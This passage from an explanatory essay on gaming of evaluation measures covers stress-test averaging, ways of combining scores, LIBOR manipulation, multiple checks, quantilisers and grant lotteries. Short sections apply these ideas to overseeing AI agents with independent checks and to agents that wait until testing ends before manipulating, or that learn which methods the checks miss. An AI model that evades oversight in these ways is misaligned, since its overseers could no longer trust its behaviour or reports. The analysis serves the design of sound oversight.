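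Averaging also delays the response when results follow a trend. If a bank's projected fall rises from 3 to 5 points and stays there, the average is 4 in the first year and reaches 5 only in the second. The Levy Economics Institute's note makes this criticism, though it points out that the delay currently keeps capital requirements higher. The overall projected fall shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, so an average would require slightly more capital than the latest test alone. The note's larger criticism is that the scenarios leave out a recession in which interest rates stay high, and averaging two tests with the same omission doesn't correct it.

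Averaging results over two years does little against gaming. If a bank uses window dressing to take 0.4 points off one year's result, its buffer falls by 0.2 points for two years instead of 0.4 points for one, so the total benefit is the same.

### Whether banks adjust their portfolios

The warnings about gaming rest more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. Barr gave no estimate of how far banks already adjust their holdings to suit the test. He pointed out that the Fed's proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase, but did not try to quantify how much capital this would cost. That acknowledgement is some evidence, because it comes from the side that favours disclosure, but it is still a prediction.

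The prediction is plausible, because Colombian officials and Kenyan phone users exploited formulas once they knew them, and a large bank has far more money and expertise than either. Banks can also legally lower their requirements by choosing what to buy. But they take the test every year and could learn something about a secret model from their results, so they may learn less from publication than a first-time applicant would.

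The 2026 results can't settle the question. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), the Fed ran that test with the methods it had described in June 2025. The freeze also meant that a better result would not reduce a bank's buffer that year. The projected fall in capital has been shrinking, but the Levy Economics Institute attributes this to higher projected revenue, in which rising long-term interest rates played a key role, rather than to lower projected losses. The trend therefore doesn't show that banks had learned to beat the test.

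Even a clear drop in risky lending by tested banks would be ambiguous evidence of gaming, because the test is supposed to make banks more careful. Better evidence would be a shift towards assets whose risk the models underestimate, or hedges that appear just before the Fed records a bank's holdings and vanish soon afterwards. Publication makes the shift in assets easier to look for, since researchers can now read the models too. They could compare banks that take the test with those just below its threshold of $100 billion in assets, which have no stress-test capital buffer to reduce.

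## Combining measures and drawing lots among the best

Other evaluators can hedge, as the Fed does with its two market shocks, by not basing their decision on any single estimate. How much protection this gives depends on how they combine the estimates.

### Averages, medians and minimums

Suppose the foundation scores charities out of 10 on letters of support, attendance records and a reading test. One charity scores 6 on all three. Inflating a score by one point costs it £100 for letters, £400 for attendance and £1,000 for the test.

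| Overall score | Cheapest way to raise it by one point | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three | Add three points to letters | £300 |
| Median (the middle score) | Add one point each to letters and attendance | £500 |
| Minimum (the lowest score) | Add one point to all three | £1,500 |

If the foundation averages the measures, the charity will game only the one that is cheapest to game, so adding a measure can lower the cost of gaming. An extra point would cost the charity £800 if the foundation averaged only attendance and the test, but £300 if it also included letters. The maximum score of 10 limits the damage, because the charity can gain only four points from letters.

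The minimum rule forces this charity to raise every score only because they start out equal. If it had 2 for letters and 8 for the others, it could raise its minimum by a point by spending £100 on letters alone. The rule also penalises bad luck. In a reversal of the optimiser's curse, the lowest of three scores with the same true value averages 0.85 below that value if each contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.

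If a charity is judged by its median score, it can abandon one measure, since scores of 6, 6 and 0 still give a 6. The median is therefore a poor rule for one agent with several jobs.

Manheim recommends adding measures even if they are crude, because whatever an evaluator leaves out has a weight of zero. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, even counting the hours of art lessons would reduce the pressure to drop them. But measures that share a weakness add little protection. For example, testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils from cheating in tests, and it takes up more class time. The evaluator also has to work out how people could game each new measure, and a complicated total may leave the people being evaluated unsure what to work on.

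### How far one bank could move LIBOR

Medians and *trimmed means*, which drop the most extreme values and average the rest, work better when several parties report on the same thing. The best-known example is LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Every working day, a panel of large banks reported the interest rate at which they could borrow from other banks. Hou and Skeie's *LIBOR* (2014) estimates that more than $300 trillion of financial contracts depended on this rate in 2013.

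The dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011, according to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which the British regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million over its submissions. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions. If *x*₁ is the lowest submission and *x*₁₆ the highest, then

LIBOR = (*x*₅ + *x*₆ + … + *x*₁₂) ÷ 8

Now suppose the lowest bank submits a very high rate instead. The calculation still drops its submission, but from the top. Every other bank moves down a place, so *x*₅ leaves the average and *x*₁₃ enters it. The rate rises by

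(*x*₁₃ − *x*₅) ÷ 8

and no single false submission can raise it further. If the honest submissions run from 5.00 to 5.15 per cent in steps of 0.01, this is an increase of 0.01 percentage points, or one *basis point*. The effect is the same whether the bank submits 6 per cent or 60. In a plain average of all 16, a false 6 per cent would add more than six basis points, and a false 60 per cent would add over 340.

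Trimming therefore limits how far one bank can move the rate, but even a submission that the calculation drops can affect the rate. The regulator quotes two Barclays traders who seem to have understood this, as they hoped the bank would be "kicked out" of the average.

The limit was usually tight before the financial crisis. Tchir (2012), a market commentator, compared the fourth-highest and fourth-lowest submissions for each day. The gap between them reached 1.5 basis points on one day between January 2006 and August 2007, so a single bank could have moved the rate by at most 0.19 basis points that day.

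Even a change that small could be profitable. In March 2006 a Barclays trader asked for a low submission because about 80 billion depended on the next three-month dollar rate. On $80 billion, one basis point over three months is worth $2 million, so 0.19 basis points would be worth about $375,000. A bank among the middle eight that changed its submission by one basis point and stayed in the middle would move the rate by an eighth of a basis point, worth $250,000. Such small changes are hard to tell from honest judgement. One of the Barclays employees who made the submissions adjusted them by one or two basis points to suit the traders, and thought the bank could still have borrowed at the rates he gave.

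### When banks coordinate

In the example with evenly spaced submissions, three banks that move their submissions from the bottom to the top raise the rate by three basis points. Five banks can raise it without limit, because trimming removes only four of their false submissions and the fifth enters the average at whatever level they choose. The median of 16 submissions would keep the effect limited unless at least eight banks colluded.

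The Financial Services Authority found at least 63 requests from Barclays traders to traders outside the bank, mostly about Euribor, a similar rate for the euro. The rate-setters published every bank's submission each day, so traders could check whether other banks had granted their requests.

*Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) uses actual submissions from 2005 to 2012 to calculate how far colluding banks could have moved each rate. It assumes that the banks with the lowest submissions switched to the highest rate submitted that day.

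| Average change, in basis points | Two banks | Three banks |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar LIBOR, trimmed mean | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Dollar LIBOR, median | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Euribor, trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Euribor, median | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The median does better in each case. Euribor was harder to move because its panel had about 40 banks. The median loses its advantage when colluders make up a large share of the panel. Only seven or eight banks set the Australian dollar rate, so three of them could have moved a median further than a plain average.

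Eisl and colleagues also considered trimming the submissions and then randomly picking one of those that remained. This made the effect of manipulation more variable but no smaller on average. The average result of such a draw is the trimmed mean, so a bank that doesn't mind risk has as much to gain from manipulation as before.

Manipulation also became easier during the crisis, when honest submissions probably differed more because some banks were in worse trouble than others. Three banks could have moved the dollar rate by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 afterwards. These figures don't show how often anyone did. Submissions varied so much from day to day that they could hardly prove manipulation, so investigators relied on emails and phone calls.

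Some false submissions were meant to protect a bank's reputation rather than to increase trading profits. During the crisis, commentators treated a high submission as a sign of weakness, and managers at Barclays ordered lower submissions to avoid bad press. Changing how the rate-setters combine the submissions doesn't remove this motive, because the bank cares about its own published number. If most banks lower their submissions, the median falls too.

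Whether individual traders committed fraud is a separate question. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five former Barclays employees (Associated Press, *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*, 2026). The UK Supreme Court had cleared two other traders in 2025 because their trial judges had instructed jurors inaccurately.

### Several checks on one claim

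An evaluator can also run several checks and reject a claim that fails any of them. Suppose each check catches a false attendance register with probability *s*. One check misses it with probability 1 − *s*. If the checks are independent, the chance that *K* of them all miss it is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*) × … × (1 − *s*) = (1 − *s*)ᴷ

With *s* at 0.5 and four checks, this is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) uses this result to argue that AI agents working for someone over long periods should face several independent checks, because a single perfect check is rarely available. By the earlier inspection formula, one such check deters cheating only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. With four checks, a penalty of a fifteenth of the gain is enough.

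The result depends on the checks being independent. If all four rely on the same forged register, they either all catch the forgery or all miss it, and it goes undetected half the time. The third column of the next table shows an intermediate case, in which the checks all succeed or all fail together one time in five and are otherwise independent.

| Number of checks | Escapes if independent | Escapes if linked one time in five | Escapes if perfectly correlated |
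|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 15% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

In the linked case, adding checks can never bring the escape rate below 10 per cent. One classroom visit may be worth more than six further checks of the paperwork.

An agent can also defeat checks that really are independent when applied to ordinary false claims. Suppose there are 100 ways to fake a register and all four checks miss the same six. A charity that picks a method at random escapes detection 6 per cent of the time, but one that knows the checks will use one of those six and always escape.

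Extra checks also wrongly reject more honest charities. If each check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest registers, four independent checks together reject 19 per cent. The foundation could require two failures before it rejects a charity, but more false registers would then get through.

### Drawing lots among the best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage from a flawed score without checking each option. She designed it for AI systems whose stated goal leaves out something people care about. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), her *quantiliser* starts from a baseline, such as the actions a person might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities from the baseline.

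The guarantee takes a few lines to prove. Let *p*(*a*) be the baseline probability of option *a*, and *h*(*a*) its hidden harm, which can't be negative. The options in the top fraction have a total probability of *q*, so the quantiliser picks each of them with probability *p*(*a*)/*q*, and never picks any of the others. No option is therefore more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the baseline. Adding up over all options,

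expected harm ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*) × *h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm of the baseline

Suppose the foundation has 1,000 proposals whose scores follow a bell curve, and the highest-scoring one is a fraud that would lose £1 million.

| How the foundation chooses | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0 | £1,000 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.75 | £10,000 |
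| At random from the top 1% | 2.67 | £100,000 |
| The highest score | 3.24 | £1,000,000 |

Choosing from the top 10 per cent keeps more than half of the advantage in score and removes 99 per cent of the expected loss. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains that no other method gets a higher expected score with the same guarantee. The post also points out that the method isn't always worthwhile. If scores barely differ, the foundation gains almost nothing by leaving the baseline.

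The guarantee is useful only if the baseline's expected loss is low. Suppose a dishonest consultancy learns the method and gets 100 frauds into the pool of 1,000, all with top scores. The baseline's expected loss rises to £100,000, so the bound is now £1 million. The top 10 per cent are all frauds, so the foundation is certain to lose £1 million. The theorem still holds, but the bound is now too high to protect the foundation. A comment under the post raises the same problem with teachers, who might all exploit a measure as far as they can.

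*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the favourable case to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It treats adversaries as a separate problem, partly because they may wait until testing is over to start manipulating. Finding no manipulation during a trial period is therefore weak evidence that there will be none later. The foundation would be safer with a baseline that applicants can't add to, such as a list of charities that were operating before it announced the grant.

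Repeated choices can also weaken the guarantee, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose serious harm occurs only if the fraud wins two years in a row. The chance of this is one in a million if each year's winner is drawn at random from all 1,000 proposals, and one in 10,000 if it is drawn from the top 10 per cent. Drawing from the top 10 per cent therefore makes the harm 100 times as likely, compared with ten times if a single win were enough to cause it.

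### Lotteries for research grants

Some research funders use a *partial lottery*. In a common form, reviewers reject the weakest proposals, fund the best and draw lots among the rest. This way, they don't have to rank proposals they can't really tell apart.

It also reduces the reward for gaming near the cut-off, because moving up a group is worth only half a grant if proposals in the middle have a 50 per cent chance. In the earlier example of charities that can add 0.2 to their scores, a bar led every 100 charities to spend ten grants' worth on gaming. If the foundation instead draws lots among charities scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, they will add at most 0.1 to cross either boundary. A fifth of the charities are within reach of a boundary and spend a quarter of a grant each on average, so total spending falls to five grants' worth. The lottery with steadily rising chances removed gaming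 altogether, but a funder would find it harder to explain.

Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by drawing lots among the proposals that reviewers judge to meet its criteria. Most applicants surveyed accepted the draw for these grants, but fewer supported it for other kinds. Most also said that it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. A draw may therefore reduce gaming less than hoped, although time spent on an application is only a rough guide to gaming, and applicants still had to satisfy the reviewers. The British Academy began a trial of a draw for its small research grants in 2022 and has reported more awards to researchers from minority ethnic backgrounds. This suggests that a draw can change who gets funded, but it is little evidence of any effect on gaming.

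A lottery also rewards people for entering more than once. A funder therefore has to limit entries per applicant and stop applicants from getting round the limit by applying under colleagues' names. Similarly, a quantiliser needs a baseline that nobody can fill with options of their own.

### Choosing the criteria afterwards

An evaluator can also decide how to score the results after seeing them. Manheim says this lets it ignore or punish any attempts at gaming it detects. For example, the foundation could collect ten measures and then drop any that charities appear to have manipulated. A charity that spent money inflating a dropped measure would have wasted that money.

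The main drawback is that the evaluator can abuse this freedom. A director who has seen the results could pick the measures on which a friend's charity did best, and then give a respectable reason for the choice. Even an honest director may end up justifying a decision already made by instinct. Charities also learn late which measures counted, so they have less chance to improve.

Manheim suggests limiting the choice in advance. The foundation could publish the full list of measures and allow itself only to drop some or change their weights, or it could leave the decision to an outsider with no stake in the result. It could also announce a procedure for drawing the weights by lot afterwards, like the random bonus weights in the earlier teaching example. The director then can't favour anyone, but some of the weight will fall on measures that matter less.

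A rule for dropping suspicious measures can be gamed. A charity with poor attendance could submit an absurdly high attendance figure so that the foundation drops the measure for everyone, including rivals that really had good attendance. The foundation could prevent this by disqualifying the suspicious entry and keeping the measure.
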